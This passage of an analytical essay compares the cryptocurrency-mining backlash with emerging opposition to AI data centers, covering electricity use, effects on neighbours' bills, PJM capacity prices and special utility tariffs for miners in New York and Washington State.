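# What the Cryptocurrency Backlash Predicts About Public and Regulatory Reactions to AI

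## Two industries that turn electricity into computation

Cryptocurrency mining and artificial intelligence (AI) both depend on buildings full of computers that use a lot of electricity. Mining met organized opposition first. From the late 2010s, towns stopped new mining sites, utilities charged miners special rates, some governments banned mining, and many people doubted that it was worth the electricity. US regulators also brought many consumer protection cases against cryptocurrency companies, then later brought fewer. Since about 2024, residents and legislators have made similar complaints about the data centers that train and run AI models. The mining dispute is several years further along, but how well it predicts the course of the AI dispute depends first on how alike the two industries are.

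### How mining works

A cryptocurrency is digital money without a bank to keep the accounts. Many computers hold copies of one shared record of payments, the blockchain, and they need a way to agree on what to add to it next. Bitcoin, which made up about 60% of the market value of all cryptocurrencies in December 2025, uses a method called proof of work. The Congressional Research Service's *Cryptocurrency Mining and the Electricity Sector* (2026), written for US lawmakers, describes the procedure, which comes down to four steps:

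1. A miner (the person or company running the computers) gathers recent payments into a block.
2. The miner's machine adds an arbitrary number to the block and puts the result through a fixed formula, which returns a string of characters. The block is valid only if that string starts with enough zeros. There is no practical way to work backwards to the right number, so the machine tries one after another.
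3. The first miner to find a valid string announces it. Everyone else can check it almost instantly, and the block joins the record.
4. The winner collects newly issued bitcoin, 3.125 per block since April 2024, plus fees from the people making payments. The losers have spent their electricity for nothing.

The hash rate is the number of these guesses that all the machines make per second. It was about 26 quintillion in March 2018 and between 840 and 1,600 quintillion in March 2026. A country's share of the hash rate is the usual measure of how much mining happens there. Most miners join pools that share out the rewards, and the pools can see their members' internet addresses. These addresses are an imperfect guide because miners can disguise their location. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin mining* (2022) reported 3% of the world's hash rate in Germany and 2% in Ireland,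 two countries where the Centre knew of no meaningful mining.

Bitcoin's software adjusts the puzzle's difficulty so that a new block appears about every ten minutes, no matter how many machines take part. Miners together therefore receive about 450 new coins a day, however much electricity they use. At the 5 March 2026 price of about $71,000 a coin, that was worth $32 million a day.

This is why a higher coin price draws in more machines. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Methodology*, which explains the Centre's index of Bitcoin's electricity use, assumes that miners run a machine only while

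income per guess ≥ electricity per guess × price of electricity

where income per guess is the dollar value of a day's new coins and fees, divided by all the guesses the network makes that day. Take a hash rate of 1,000 quintillion, the March 2026 coin price and the Centre's assumed electricity price of 5 cents per kilowatt-hour, and leave out the fees. A machine then pays for its power if it needs no more than about 27 joules per trillion guesses. Two models on the market in 2025, the Antminer S19 XP Hyd and the Whatsminer M50S, need about 21 and 26. The older Antminer S9 needs 98 and would lose money every hour.

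If the coin price doubled, the limit would also double, to about 53 joules. Some retired machines would become profitable again, and miners would order new ones. Each extra machine raises the hash rate and lowers everybody's income per guess, until the least efficient machine still running barely breaks even. The network ends up using more electricity to issue the same 450 coins a day. The Congressional Research Service describes this happening after the price rise of December 2017. It also cites a US Department of Energy model in which each $1,000 monthly rise in the price was associated with 0.58 terawatt-hours (TWh) more electricity use by American miners.

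Defenders of mining argue that it isn't pure waste, because a higher hash rate makes fraud more expensive. Anyone who wants to falsify the record has to out-compute the rest of the network. This security is a real benefit, but a person sending a payment will hardly notice whether the network made twice as many guesses that day. Proof of work is also not the only option. Ethereum, the second-largest cryptocurrency network, gave it up in September 2022 and now uses 7.87 gigawatt-hours a year, according to Cambridge Judge Business School's *New report maps Ethereum's climate footprint with new precision* (2026), while Bitcoin uses more than 20,000 times as much.

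### What an AI data center does

A data center houses many computers and keeps them powered, cool and connected. *Compute at Scale* (Pilz and Heim, 2023) describes the usual layout: racks of servers, equipment to step down the grid's high voltage, batteries and diesel generators in case the grid fails, and a cooling system that uses 10 to 30% of the electricity. An AI data center adds thousands of specialized chips, with links fast enough for them to work on one problem together. The chips train models, adjusting their internal numbers over a huge body of data, and run the finished models to answer requests, which is called inference.

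AI has no equivalent of Bitcoin's fixed daily prize. Its electricity use depends on how many tasks people want done, how much computation each task takes and how efficiently the chips do it. The International Energy Agency (IEA) tracks all three, and its 2026 report *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* reports that the energy needed per task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year. If AI text queries replaced every conventional internet search, they would need less than 4 TWh a year. Total use has still risen, because there are more users and because video generation, reasoning and agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves) can take hundreds or thousands of times more energy than a short text answer. More efficient machines have not reduced total electricity use in either industry, but AI's customers get more output for the extra electricity, while the number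 of new bitcoins stays the same.

The two industries also differ as electricity customers. Mining computers can sit in basic buildings and shut down whenever power gets expensive, while AI servers need better cooling, better networks and much higher reliability, according to The Energy Mag's *Bitcoin Power Use Jumps 38% with Greener Energy Mix*. Miners also care more about the price of electricity, which made up over 80% of their cash operating costs, excluding the purchase of machines, in the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Cambridge Digital Mining Industry Report* (2025). A table that Ethereum's co-founder Vitalik Buterin shared in October 2026 puts electricity at 46% of the cost of mining, and equipment at about 76% of the cost of AI inference. EconoTimes' *Ethereum Co-Founder Vitalik Buterin's Chart Puts Bitcoin (BTC) Mining Electricity at 46%* notes that the two estimates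 use different units, so they support only the rough conclusion that higher electricity prices hurt miners more than AI companies.

### Size, owners and users

The table lists the main figures. The figures for the size of AI sites come from the IEA's 2025 study, as reported in Down To Earth's *Energy demand for data centres to double by 2030, AI biggest driver* and a summary in the trade outlet NS Energy.

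| | Bitcoin mining | Data centers | Sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity use | About 190 TWh a year (annualized, December 2025, preliminary) | 485 TWh in 2025 for all data centers; 950 TWh projected for 2030 | The Energy Mag; IEA |
| Typical site | About 100 megawatts (MW), the average of 101 US sites in 2023 | 10–25 MW if conventional, 100 MW or more if AI-focused; the largest under construction use about 20 times as much as a typical AI site (2025) | Congressional Research Service; Down To Earth; NS Energy |
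| Jobs per megawatt | Below 1 (a ceiling derived from 2024 costs) | No dependable count | Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance |
| Owners | Specialist firms; of 49 surveyed in 2024, 41% were listed and 59% private | Mostly large technology companies for the biggest sites (2023) | Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance; Pilz and Heim |
| Users of the output | People who hold or send bitcoin, anywhere in the world | People and businesses that use AI and other online services | Congressional Research Service; Pilz and Heim |

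Alexander Neumueller of the Cambridge Centre gave the 190 TWh figure for Bitcoin in a talk, ahead of a report due later in 2026, and it relies on a survey of firms with a little over half of the world's hash rate. It replaces the Centre's estimate of 138 TWh for June 2024, which was about 0.54% of the world's electricity. Van Rooyen (2026), in *Remember when bitcoin was killing the planet?*, still used the older estimate in September to argue that Bitcoin's consumption had "barely moved in years" and that AI already used as much. If Neumueller is right, Bitcoin's consumption grew by 38% in eighteen months, and AI, at 138 TWh, would still have been well below it at the end of 2025. The IEA's 485 TWh can't be used to compare AI with Bitcoin, because it also covers the data centers behind banking, video streaming and everything else online.

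So AI's electricity use is probably not yet many times Bitcoin's, but it is growing much faster and has much more money behind it. AI-focused data centers used 50% more electricity in 2025 than in 2024, and the IEA expects their use to triple by 2030. World electricity demand grew by 3% in 2025, according to the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*. In Texas, the operator of the main grid was tracking about 226 gigawatts (GW) of requests from large loads in December 2025, 73% of it for data centers and 9% for mining. Developers will not build all of that, but the eight-to-one ratio of data centers to mining is a fair indication of where the pressure on grids now comes from. Five technology companies made over $400 billion of capital investments in 2025, largely in data centers, and the IEA expected them to invest 75% more in 2026. By comparison, all the bitcoin issued in a year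 is worth about $12 billion at the March 2026 price.

A mining site and an ordinary AI site are about the same size, so a town asked to host 100 MW of either faces a similar request. The largest AI projects are much bigger than the average American mining site. They also tend to have more neighbors, while miners can go wherever power is cheap. Kauf (2026), in *Key questions on energy and AI*, a presentation for the IEA, counted 21 large AI data centers under construction in the United States and found 19 of them within 65 kilometers of a city of at least 100,000 people.

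Jobs per megawatt matter to a town weighing such a request, but reliable counts are scarce for both industries. For mining, the Cambridge survey at least provides enough data to estimate an upper limit. The median miner spent $55.50 per megawatt-hour, including $45 for electricity, which left $10.50 for wages, repairs, rent and other costs. A 100 MW site running at 80% of capacity uses about 700,000 megawatt-hours a year, so it would have roughly $7.4 million for those costs. If all of that went to wages of $75,000 a year (an illustrative figure), the site would employ about 100 people, or one per megawatt. The true number of jobs must be lower, probably much lower. The same calculation gives no useful limit for AI data centers, because Pilz and Heim estimate that running a large one costs millions of dollars per megawatt per year, mainly for power and hardware upkeep.

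The industries differ most in ownership. Miners are specialist firms that few people outside the business could name. Pilz and Heim found that Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Apple built most of the largest data centers, and that about 40% of data centers of all sizes belonged to landlords who host other companies' machines. Opponents of AI data centers therefore have more familiar and much richer targets. According to the IEA, even these companies cannot fund the expansion themselves, so its pace depends on what lenders and shareholders expect to earn. A backlash could slow construction by lowering those expected returns, as well as by leading officials to refuse permits. The AI companies also have many more customers to lose than miners do, and the main model providers reported a threefold rise in active users over the past year.

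### Two backlashes and a test

The dispute over mining goes back to about 2016, when the researcher Alex de Vries began publishing a running estimate of Bitcoin's energy use. Mining companies sought cheap hydroelectric power in New York State in 2017, and in 2018 the state's utility regulator let municipal power authorities set a separate tariff for them. Quebec capped the power available to miners in 2019. China banned mining in 2021, and two Swedish agencies called for a ban that November (de Vries, Gallersdörfer and colleagues, 2022, *Revisiting Bitcoin's carbon footprint*). New York's two-year statewide moratorium and Ethereum's change of method came in 2022. In early 2024 the US Energy Information Administration began a survey of miners' electricity use and then withdrew it. New York published a draft report on mining's effects in May 2025.

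The AI chronology is shorter and unfinished. Large-load requests in Texas totaled 63 GW in 2024 and had more than tripled by the end of 2025. The IEA published its first major study of AI's energy demand in April 2025. Members of Congress introduced the Clean Cloud Act in 2025, which would collect data from both mining sites and data centers. They followed it with the Data Center Transparency Act and the PRICE Act, which would require large data centers to generate their own power. In March 2026 the Energy Information Administration announced voluntary pilot studies of data centers' energy use. The IEA's 2026 report listed local opposition among the industry's growing difficulties.

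A strict comparison of any two of these events covers the grievance, the instrument the government used, and the outcome. In the federal surveys of miners and data centers, the grievance was the same, since officials did not know how much electricity either industry used. The instruments were only partly the same. The Energy Information Administration obtained an emergency clearance to collect data from miners, but for data centers it started with volunteers and plans a mandatory survey later, after public comment. Mining companies went to court, and the agency dropped its survey on 1 March 2024 as part of its negotiations with them. The shared grievance alone would have suggested that the agency would drop the data center studies too, but they were still going ahead in April 2026.

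Even a pair that matches on all three counts gives no probability. Estimating that a moratorium has a 30% chance of lasting would require many moratoriums on comparable industries and a count of how many lasted. The many local disputes over cryptocurrency all involve one industry in one decade, and the same coin price pushed miners into all those towns at about the same time. Ten such disputes are therefore much weaker evidence than ten unrelated ones would be. Selection is also a problem, because people choose cryptocurrency for its resemblance to AI in electricity use, and a comparison with nuclear power or fracking might support a different prediction.

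A single case can show that a mechanism exists and what conditions it needs. The coin price drew miners into towns with cheap power because they could move easily and had little to pay for except electricity. An AI company spends most of its money on equipment and needs a reliable site, so cheap power should attract it less. Later events could prove this prediction wrong, and we can't estimate from the mining record how much weaker the attraction will be.

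## How a large computing load raises its neighbors' electricity bills

A mining company or a data center pays for the electricity it uses, so it isn't obvious why its arrival should cost the neighbors anything. The reason is that a utility's customers mostly pay an average of what its power costs, while the extra power for a newcomer usually costs more than that average. It works like this:

1. The newcomer adds to the demand on the local utility.
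2. The utility is already using its cheapest power, so it buys more expensive power on the open market. It may also have to build lines or substations.
3. The utility passes on the cost. Many bills include a pass-through charge, which goes up and down with what the utility pays for power, and all customers pay it at the same rate per kilowatt-hour.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a village uses 4,000 megawatt-hours (MWh) of electricity a month. Its utility gets 3,000 of them from a hydroelectric dam at $15 each and buys the other 1,000 on the market at $45, so it charges customers the average cost of $22.50. A 5 MW mining site then opens and, running day and night, uses 3,600 MWh a month, all of which the utility has to buy at $45. The average rises by 47%, to about $33. The villagers now pay $133,000 a month for electricity that used to cost them $90,000. The miner pays $119,000 for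 power that cost the utility $162,000, and the villagers' extra $43,000 covers the difference.

### Akron and Plattsburgh

In February 2018 an association of 36 municipal utilities in New York State asked the state's regulator to let them charge cryptocurrency miners separately. Each utility gets a limited amount of cheap hydropower. When it runs short, it buys more electricity on the market and recovers the cost from all its customers through a pass-through charge. The New York Public Service Commission's *Order Approving Tariff Amendments with Modifications* (2018) includes the utilities' evidence, which comes mainly from two places.

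In the village of Akron, the utilities estimated that supplying one prospective 5 MW customer would raise annual power costs by about 54% and the average household's total bill by about 30%. The bill would rise by less because it also covers costs such as wires and staff. In the city of Plattsburgh, two miners were already drawing more than 11 MW together. They added over $200,000 to the city's energy costs in January 2018, and the average household's bill rose by more than 6%. The Congressional Research Service later put that household increase at nearly $10 for the month.

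The effect was smaller in Plattsburgh at least partly because the city is bigger. Its electricity system was the largest of the 36, at 122 MW, so the miners made up about a tenth of it. Most of the others were much smaller, and in the smallest, at 1.5 MW, a single 5 MW customer would have more than quadrupled demand.

Both figures came from utilities that wanted to charge miners more, and the Commission approved their request as an emergency, without waiting for public comment. The 30% was a forecast for a customer that had not yet connected. January 2018 fell in an unusually cold winter, when power from the market was expensive. So neither figure measures what a typical town paid over a typical year. Other data do clearly show the miners' demand in Plattsburgh. In *When cryptomining comes to town*, Benetton, Compiani and Morse (2023) plotted electricity use by businesses there and found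 that it rose by almost 150% in January 2018, while use in the neighboring town of Peru followed its usual winter pattern.

The utilities also worried that miners could leave as quickly as they had come, and that other customers would then have to finish paying for any substations built for the miners. The Commission accepted both arguments and let the utilities set special terms for miners.

### An estimate for all of upstate New York

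The problem in Akron depends on a small utility running out of cheap power. The economists Benetton and colleagues looked for a wider effect that would reach towns with no miners. New York's grid operator accepts offers from power plants, starting with the cheapest, until it has enough power. The last plant it needs sets the price for everyone, with adjustments for distance and congested lines. If miners anywhere on the grid raise demand enough to require a more expensive plant, all customers pay more, even for power from the cheap plants.

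The difficulty is separating the miners' effect from everything else that moves electricity prices. Price and consumption can both rise in a cold month, for example, so a simple comparison suggests that people use more electricity when it costs more. The economists got exactly that result when they tried it. They needed an instrument, meaning something that changes the price of electricity but has no other influence on how much of it people use. They chose the price of Bitcoin, because miners run more machines when it is high. Their calculation had four steps:

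1. They compared monthly electricity prices in upstate towns with the price of Bitcoin. When Bitcoin rose by 10%, electricity rose by about 1.4%.
2. They used the electricity price that Bitcoin predicted to estimate how customers respond. A 10% increase led households to use about 0.7% less and small businesses about 1.8% less (elasticities of -0.07 and -0.18). Other ways of allowing for the weather gave larger responses, between -0.24 and -0.32.
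3. They predicted electricity prices at Bitcoin's 2016 average, about $600, and at its 2018 average, about $7,500. They treated the difference as the work of miners.
4. They added up what customers lost:

loss = ∫ D(p) dp, from p₀ to p₁

where p₀ is the electricity price without mining, p₁ is the price with it, and D(p) is the amount customers would buy at price p. Because people barely cut back, the loss is close to the amount they use times the increase in price.

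| | Effect per year | Number affected | Total per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Households | -$88 each | 2.32 million | -$204 million |
| Small businesses | -$168 each | 550,000 | -$92 million |
| Extra local taxes | +$29 per resident | 1.34 million | +$39 million |
| Net | | | -$257 million |

An earlier draft, *When cryptomining comes to town* (2022), estimated the loss at $189 million for households and $90 million for small businesses. Tax revenue, estimated by comparing towns in mining counties with other towns as Bitcoin's price changed, offsets roughly 14% of what households and small businesses lose. That share may be too high, because the tax equation as written implies only about $15 per resident when Bitcoin rises from $600 to $7,500, although simpler before-and-after comparisons give $27 to $34.

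The economists estimated that electricity companies gained up to $415 million in extra revenue and at least $62 million in extra profit. Much of what customers lost therefore went to the companies, and where a town owns its utility, some of that money may return to residents.

### Is $296 million plausible?

Benetton and colleagues argue that hardly any households change their electricity use because Bitcoin's price has risen. That seems right, and it supports using Bitcoin's price to estimate how customers respond to electricity prices. The $296 million figure rests on a stronger assumption, that mining was the only reason electricity prices moved with Bitcoin's price.

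There is good reason to doubt this, because the data cover only 36 months and every town faces the same Bitcoin price in any given month. The 3,251 household observations contain just 36 separate Bitcoin prices. The instrument scores about 700 on the standard test of strength, where 10 is the usual minimum, but that score overstates the evidence because the calculation allows for links between months in the same town and not between towns in the same month.

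Bitcoin's price also peaked during the cold winter of 2017–18. The economists control for temperature but list no control for the price of natural gas, which tends to jump in cold weather and often sets the price of electricity in New York. In their month-to-month comparisons, a 10% rise in Bitcoin's price goes with a rise of almost 5% in electricity prices. When they compare three-month averages, the rise in electricity prices is almost 10%. Mining can't plausibly have had that large an effect, so something else was probably moving the two prices together.

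The implied price increase is also very large. Bitcoin cost about 12.5 times as much in 2018 as in 2016, and 12.5 to the power of 0.145 (the exact figure behind the 1.4%) is about 1.44. The estimate therefore implies that mining raised wholesale electricity prices across upstate New York by 44%. We don't know how much mining there was, because there was no public register of sites. If it was 100 MW, or nine times as much as in Plattsburgh, the miners used about 0.9 million MWh a year, and their neighbors lost roughly $340 for each MWh the miners used, when the average wholesale price was $27 per MWh. The $200,000 in Plattsburgh works out to only about $24 per MWh of mining, if the miners ran all month.

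A small load can cost its neighbors far more than the price of its own power when supply is tight, but supply in upstate New York would have had to be very tight all year to produce the paper's total. The paper's robustness checks don't resolve this doubt, because they vary how strongly customers respond to prices, which hardly affects the total.

Another comparison in the same paper is more credible. After 2016, revenue from households and small businesses grew about 5% more at utilities that served mining towns than at other utilities, with no clear change in the amount of electricity sold. This evidence is weak too, because Plattsburgh and Massena were the only municipal utilities that counted as hosts, but the estimate is close to the 6% that Plattsburgh reported. Mining therefore very probably raised bills in the towns that hosted it, but the regional total is likely too high, perhaps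 by a lot.

Benetton and Compiani disclose funding from Ripple, a cryptocurrency company, through its University Blockchain Research Initiative. Ripple's business centers on XRP, which isn't mined, so a finding against mining wouldn't hurt the company and might help it. Nothing in the paper suggests that the funding affected the results, and the problems with the data matter more.

In Texas, where mining grew much larger, it raised electricity costs by $1.8 billion a year, or 4.7%, according to an estimate by the consultancy Wood Mackenzie quoted in Earthjustice's *How much do we subsidize cryptocurrency mining's electricity use?* Earthjustice, an environmental law group that opposes miners before state regulators, doesn't explain how Wood Mackenzie got the number.

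### Shortages instead of higher prices

In China, provincial governments fixed electricity prices and rarely changed them, so a mining site could leave its neighbors short of power but couldn't raise their bills. Benetton and colleagues compared 52 inland cities that had mining with more than 150 that did not, from 2011 to 2017. After mining took off in 2016, investment in buildings and equipment fell by about 19% in the mining cities relative to the others. Wages fell by 10% and total output by 8%, while city government budgets showed no clear change.

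The economists think miners took electricity from factories that would have employed more people. But they have no direct measure of shortages, and the mining cities already used nearly twice as much energy as the others and were closer to power plants. The two groups followed similar trends before 2016, which makes the comparison more credible. Still, a slump in energy-intensive industries after 2015 could have produced the same pattern, and a 10% fall in a whole city's wages seems large to attribute to mining.

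Data centers can cause the same kind of shortage. The paper cites Nammo, a Norwegian ammunition maker that complained in 2023 that it couldn't expand because a data center for TikTok was using so much electricity. The local utility replied that it served customers in the order they applied and could not supply more without new infrastructure.

### When a new load lowers rates

As Benetton and colleagues point out, the mechanism doesn't depend on what the computers are doing, so AI data centers can raise their neighbors' bills in the same way. But a new customer can also lower other people's bills. Much of what a utility spends on wires, staff and existing power plants stays the same when it sells a bit more electricity. If a new customer pays a share of those fixed costs, everyone else has less to pay. Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a US government research center,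 have found that growth in electricity demand can lower average rates for this reason.

The neighbors come out ahead if

what the newcomer pays above the cost of its own power > yearly cost of new lines and plants to serve it + (rise in the market price × electricity the neighbors use)

For example, a utility that sells 10 TWh a year and has fixed costs of $500 million needs 5 cents per kilowatt-hour to cover them. A data center that uses 1 TWh a year and pays the same 5 cents toward fixed costs brings in $50 million. If the utility has enough spare lines and plants to serve it, all of that money can go toward lowering other customers' rates. Those savings disappear if the data center raises the market price of power by half a cent per kilowatt-hour, which costs the other customers $50 million, or if it requires new transmission lines that cost $50 million a year.

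The New York Public Service Commission acted against miners, but it also recognized that they would still pay the ordinary base rates, which could bring the towns significant extra revenue. It told the utilities to set that money aside for the benefit of their customers.

A lower average rate doesn't always mean lower household bills. In the figures that Benetton and colleagues use, New York households paid 17.6 cents per kilowatt-hour and industrial customers paid 6.7 cents. Suppose a utility sells 10 TWh at an average of 13 cents, then adds a data center that buys 1 TWh at 6.7 cents. The average falls to 12.4 cents even though no household pays less than before. To know whether load growth helps households, we have to look at household rates separately.

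A new load is most likely to help its neighbors where the grid has spare capacity and its owner pays for the connection. The region with the most data centers has no spare capacity left.

### Capacity prices in PJM

PJM Interconnection runs the largest US grid, which serves 67 million people in 13 states and Washington, DC, and includes the data centers of Northern Virginia. Its customers pay for both energy and capacity. In a capacity auction, power plant owners promise that their plants will be available during a later year, and PJM tries to buy enough capacity to cover the highest demand it expects, plus a reserve. An AI data center that keeps running at peak times adds its full load to that requirement, while a miner who shuts down adds little, so AI should raise capacity costs more per megawatt than mining does.

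The price per megawatt per day has gone up more than tenfold, according to the State of New Jersey's *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (2026):

| Year of delivery (June to May) | Capacity price per megawatt-day |
|---|---|
| 2024/25 | $28.92 |
| 2025/26 | $269.92 |
| 2026/27 | $329.17 |
| 2027/28 | $333.44 |
| 2028/29 | $325.00 |

Price caps held down prices in the last three auctions. In the latest, PJM bought 138,318 MW from power plants and from customers who agreed to cut their use (PJM, 2026). At $325 per megawatt per day, that capacity costs $16.4 billion for a year. The total was still 6,831 MW short of what PJM considers safe. Without the cap, the price would have been $554.72, according to the trade site Techstrong.it. Power plants take years to build, so a higher price adds little supply in time, and a small increase in forecast demand can push the price to the cap.

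PJM's independent market monitor, Monitoring Analytics, estimates the data centers' share of auction costs by recalculating the auctions without them. *Data centers drove $6.3B in PJM capacity auction costs* (Howland, 2026) reported in July that, by this estimate, data centers accounted for $6.3 billion, or 38%, of the latest auction's total and nearly half of the $63.6 billion total for the last four auctions. *PJM enlists states in plan to hold Big Tech accountable* (Chilsen, 2026), written for an Illinois consumer group, gives the data centers' share over the four auctions as $29.4 billion and describes all of it as a cost to consumers.

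That is about $7.4 billion a year, or 25 times the disputed total for mining in upstate New York. It comes to about $110 a year for each person in the region, but businesses pay much of it. Existing data centers also pay part of it, so Chilsen overstates the cost to everyone else.

Most of the money is for data centers that did not exist when PJM held the auctions. Energy Central's *Data centers were 40% of PJM capacity costs in last auction* reports that forecasts of new data centers added $21.3 billion to the three auctions up to December 2025, while the monitor's total for new and existing data centers was $23.1 billion. AI companies can therefore raise bills in PJM before they use the electricity they plan to use, whereas miners in Plattsburgh raised bills through the electricity they actually used.

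Some analysts put more of the blame on PJM. Boswall, Knuhtsen and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026), in *$12B of US ratepayers' money wasted on a modeling mistake*, argue that badly designed auctions are the main reason bills in the region have risen by around 20%. They rebuilt the model PJM uses to decide how much capacity to buy and estimate that errors in PJM's original cost residents $12 billion between 2025 and 2027. They work for a research firm that sells access to its version of the model, so they have an interest in finding faults in PJM's.

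Their claim is compatible with the monitor's. When supply is this tight, removing either the data centers or the modeling errors could lower the price substantially. The two estimates can therefore overlap, and adding them together or subtracting one from the other would be wrong. PJM's *2027/2028 BRA Reserve Target Shortfall Report* attributes the 2027/28 shortfall to the surge in data centers combined with trouble in global supply chains.

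Capacity is also only one part of the cost of power. In August, Howland (2026) reported in *Data center load made up 9% of PJM wholesale costs* that PJM's wholesale costs for the year so far had risen 46%, or about $18 billion, to $56.7 billion. Data centers' 9% share is about $5 billion, so even if all of it were new, it would explain less than a third of the increase. A politician who blames data centers for the whole increase is exaggerating, but $5 billion in part of a year is still a serious grievance.

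How much of this reaches a household depends on the utility. PJM cautions that $16.4 billion is not the total cost to customers, because some utilities own their plants or have contracts that the auction price doesn't affect, according to Power Magazine's *PJM's 2028/2029 Capacity Auction Falls Short of Reliability Standard*. For other customers, capacity is only part of the bill. Utility Dive expects little change in bills in June 2028, because the new price is close to the last one, but bills will stay high. It quotes an energy executive's estimate that capacity charges for a 10 MW industrial customer will rise from around $6,000 a month in 2024 to roughly $70,000 a month in 2028.

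This grievance is harder to settle than the one in Plattsburgh because of its timing. When a miner there switched off, the city could stop buying extra power almost at once. PJM has already held the main auctions for the period up to May 2029, so its customers face prices near the cap until then even if AI companies cancel many projects. Some cancellations are likely. Seth Blumsack, an energy economist at Penn State University, warned in WHYY's *Pa., N.J. and Del. could see increased risk of power outages* that the projected demand may not appear.

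PJM has proposed to leave large loads out of the auctions unless they bring their own capacity, and to cut their power first in an emergency. In November, consumer advocates and the market monitor asked PJM to postpone the December auction until data centers are out of the forecast, warning that going ahead could cost consumers billions of dollars (Howland, 2026, *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction until data centers cut*).

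## Special electricity rates for miners and data centers

A utility can protect its other customers by charging a large new customer separately. It usually does this with a large-load tariff, a set of prices and contract terms for customers whose demand is big enough to change the utility's costs or plans. The tariff is based on cost causation, the principle that the customers who cause a cost should pay it. A higher price was not enough for miners, because they could leave before paying last month's bill or the cost of a substation built to serve them.

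### New York's Rider A

Rider A, the tariff that New York's municipal utilities proposed in February 2018 and the New York Public Service Commission approved in March, has a clause for each of these risks. It covers new and existing customers that meet three conditions:

- Their demand is above 300 kilowatts (kW).
- Their equipment uses more than 250 kilowatt-hours of electricity per square foot a year.
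- They don't qualify for the state program that gives cheap hydropower to employers.

The second condition singles out buildings full of computers. A customer drawing 300 kW around the clock meets it if the equipment occupies less than about 10,500 square feet. The densest existing customer without a hydropower allocation, an industrial packaging company, used about 150 kilowatt-hours per square foot. The third condition exempts factories, because an existing business needs at least 50 jobs per megawatt to get the hydropower, and mining provides less than one job per megawatt. None of the conditions mentions cryptocurrency, so Rider A would very probably also apply to an AI data center that moved to Plattsburgh.

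Customers under Rider A pay the ordinary base rates but have their own pass-through charge, which covers the extra power the utility buys for them. In the invented village, a 5 MW mining site paid $119,000 a month for power that cost the utility $162,000. Under Rider A, the miner pays the full $162,000, and the villagers' monthly cost falls from $133,000 back to $90,000.

The customer also pays for a study of whether the local system can carry the load. If the utility has to add or enlarge equipment, the customer pays the entire cost upfront and gets money back over the next ten years:

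yearly refund = the smaller of (upfront payment ÷ 10) and (what the customer paid that year for everything except power)

Suppose a miner pays $2 million for a substation and then $250,000 a year in base charges. The refund is $200,000 a year, so the miner recovers the full $2 million after ten years. A miner who pays only $120,000 a year in base charges recovers $1.2 million over the same period. A miner who leaves after three years of full refunds recovers $600,000 and loses the other $1.4 million. The utility never refunds more in a year than the miner paid it, so the villagers don't finance the substation.

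The last clause requires a deposit, or a bank's letter of credit, worth two estimated monthly bills. Utilities bill for power after customers use it, so a miner who disappears can owe for the month just billed and the weeks since.

### Grant and Chelan counties

Central Washington had faced the same problem earlier. Public utility districts (PUDs), which are local utilities with elected commissioners, sell cheap electricity there from dams on the Columbia River. The threshold of 250 kilowatt-hours per square foot appears in Chelan PUD's *High Density Load* (2018), a rate schedule for server farms that took effect in January 2017, more than a year before Rider A.

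That schedule still priced energy at Chelan's cost of production, and it could not cope with the demand from miners that followed the bitcoin price rise of late 2017. According to Chelan PUD's *Cryptocurrency Staff Report*, miners had formally applied for over 200 MW by early 2018, as much as the district's entire average load. The staff proposed a separate class for miners, who would pay market prices for energy. They argued that miners were easier to move than ordinary server farms and much harder to forecast. They saw no single foreseeable event that could halve the district's existing demand within a year, but a fall in the bitcoin price might do so if miners came to make up half of demand. The proposed energy charge was about 5.3 cents per kilowatt-hour, compared with 2.7 cents under the server-farm rate.

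Neighboring Grant County had a bigger influx. Grant PUD reported that more than 125 mining companies requested a total of 1,500 MW in 2017, compared with its average load of 600 MW. The miners disputed the figure and accused the utility of not seriously trying to find out how many of them would come. Their objection was reasonable, because an inquiry costs a miner almost nothing. But even a tenth of 1,500 MW would have been a quarter of the utility's average load.

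The utility's solution was a new customer class called "evolving industries." The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Washington's *Order Granting in Part Defendants' Renewed Motion for Summary Judgment* (2020) lists the three risks that the staff look for:

- Regulatory risk: new rules could make the industry unviable.
- Business risk: the industry is unproven and depends heavily on the value of one product.
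- Concentration risk: the industry's existing and requested load exceeds 5% of the utility's total.

An industry belongs in the class if it has the concentration risk and at least one of the other two. The staff review the classification every year. Customers in the class wait in a second queue, behind all traditional customers, and pay Rate Schedule 17, which Grant PUD planned to phase in over three years. The prices up to 2021 come from the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Washington's *Order Denying Plaintiffs' Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2019), and those for 2026 come from Grant PUD's *Rate Schedule No. 17* (2026). The last column gives the calculated average price for a constant 1 MW load.

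| | Monthly fee | Energy, per kWh | Peak demand, per kW | Average price per kWh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary large customer, 2019 | $148 | 1.9–2.1¢ | $4.96 | 2.6¢ |
| Schedule 17, April 2019 | $500 | 2.2¢ | $8.00 | 3.4¢ |
| Schedule 17, planned for April 2020 | $750 | 2.5¢ | $19.00 | 5.2¢ |
| Schedule 17, planned for April 2021 | $1,000 | 3.5¢ | $30.00 | 7.8¢ |
| Schedule 17, April 2026 | $1,000 | 3.3¢ | $12.90 | 5.2¢ |

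The full rate would have tripled a steady miner's bill. The miners estimated a larger increase, of 295% to 400%. A miner who switched off for part of the month would have come closer to that estimate, because the peak charge stays the same when usage falls. In 2026 the rate class still exists, at about a third below the highest planned price. It now also has a minimum charge, based on 75% of the customer's highest demand in the past year.

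### The miners' lawsuit

A group of miners sued Grant PUD in December 2018, saying that the new rate would bankrupt them. Bitcoin's price had fallen sharply, and their lawyer told the court that if there had ever been a flood of requests, it was now "at most a trickle," the Northwest News Network reported. The argument probably helped the utility as much as the miners, because the new rate class was meant to guard against demand that could shrink that much within two years.

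The miners lost in the district court in 2020 and again on appeal in March 2021. FindLaw's *Cytline, LLC v. Public Utility District No. 2 of Grant County* gives the reasoning of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, on their four main claims:

1. The miners argued that the rate burdened commerce between states, which the Constitution restricts states from doing. The court found that the utility had created the rate to deal with a sudden influx of requests and sold the power only to operations inside the county. Lower profits for companies that trade across state lines were not enough.
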